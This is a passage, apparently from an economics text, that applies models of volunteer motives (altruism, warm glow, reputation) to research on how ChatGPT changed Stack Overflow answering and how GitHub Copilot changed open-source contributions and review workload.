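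Kim and colleagues suggest that some of the askers had always been willing to help but lacked the knowledge or confidence to write an answer. Under the condition for giving, a(1 + r) + b ≥ c, a person who appears to free ride may have weak motives a and b or face a high cost c. A lower cost can lead either a perfect altruist or a warm-glow giver to answer, so the new answers are weak evidence of which motive produced them. The 611 new answerers are only about 15 percent of the askers who had not answered before, and some would presumably have started without ChatGPT.

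The askers gave more answers after ChatGPT appeared, but the share that the person with the problem accepted fell by 2 percentage points, while the regular answerers' share rose by about 2.3 points. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the askers had moved to harder questions or faced more competition, and suggest that the askers' answers may have contained more errors. A perfect altruist would want to know if their answers were wrong, because a wrong answer can do harm, but someone who values the act of answering may carry on until the lack of recognition takes away the warm glow.

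Regular answerers who cut back may have believed that ChatGPT now met the need, missed having an audience, or found fewer questions worth answering. Neither these data nor those on total activity measure motives directly. Researchers could learn more by comparing questions that chatbots answer well with questions they answer badly, among volunteers whose answers get equally many readers. Perfect altruists should move to the questions that chatbots answer badly, while people who mainly want to be read would have no reason to move.

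### Open-source software with an AI assistant

Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, can have all the motives in the model at once. *Private Benefits, Warm Glow, and Reputation* (Conley and Kung, 2010) describes contributors who want to use the finished program, enjoy contributing and want others to see them as important to a valuable project. In their theory, one person's work can make others more or less willing to contribute. A programmer may leave a task to someone else, or may join a project because other people's work has made contributing to it better for the programmer's reputation.

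Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, compared projects on the website GitHub where volunteers began to use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, with projects where nobody used it, from January 2021 to December 2022. Code contributions rose by 5.9 percent in the projects that used Copilot. The number of people contributing code rose by 3.4 percent, and the amount each contributed rose by 2.1 percent.

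Copilot therefore seems to have increased voluntary work on these projects, while ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow. One likely reason is that a chatbot's answer can replace a volunteer's, whereas a project can't use Copilot's suggestion until somebody checks and contributes it. Copilot makes contributing easier without much reducing the need for contributors. Song and colleagues argue that it may also increase the benefits of contributing, because it helps developers explore new ideas. It could weaken other motives, since code that took little skill to write is less useful as practice or as proof of ability.

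The projects that used Copilot may have been about to grow anyway. A project also counted as using Copilot only in months when one of its developers used it, which is more likely when many developers are at work. Song and colleagues matched each project's earlier history with that of similar projects and got consistent results from several other methods, but they could not assign the tool at random.

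The extra contributions also made more work for others. The time needed to review and combine new code rose by 8 percent, as more people joined longer discussions. The increase was greater for code from occasional contributors than for code from the core developers who run a project, whose contributions also grew more. Projects still added more code on time. But a perfect altruist would subtract the reviewers' time from the value of a contribution, while someone who contributes for warm glow or reputation might not consider it. If reviewers are volunteers too, a large number of easy contributions could wear out the people the project most depends on. The records end in 2022, too early to show whether this happened.
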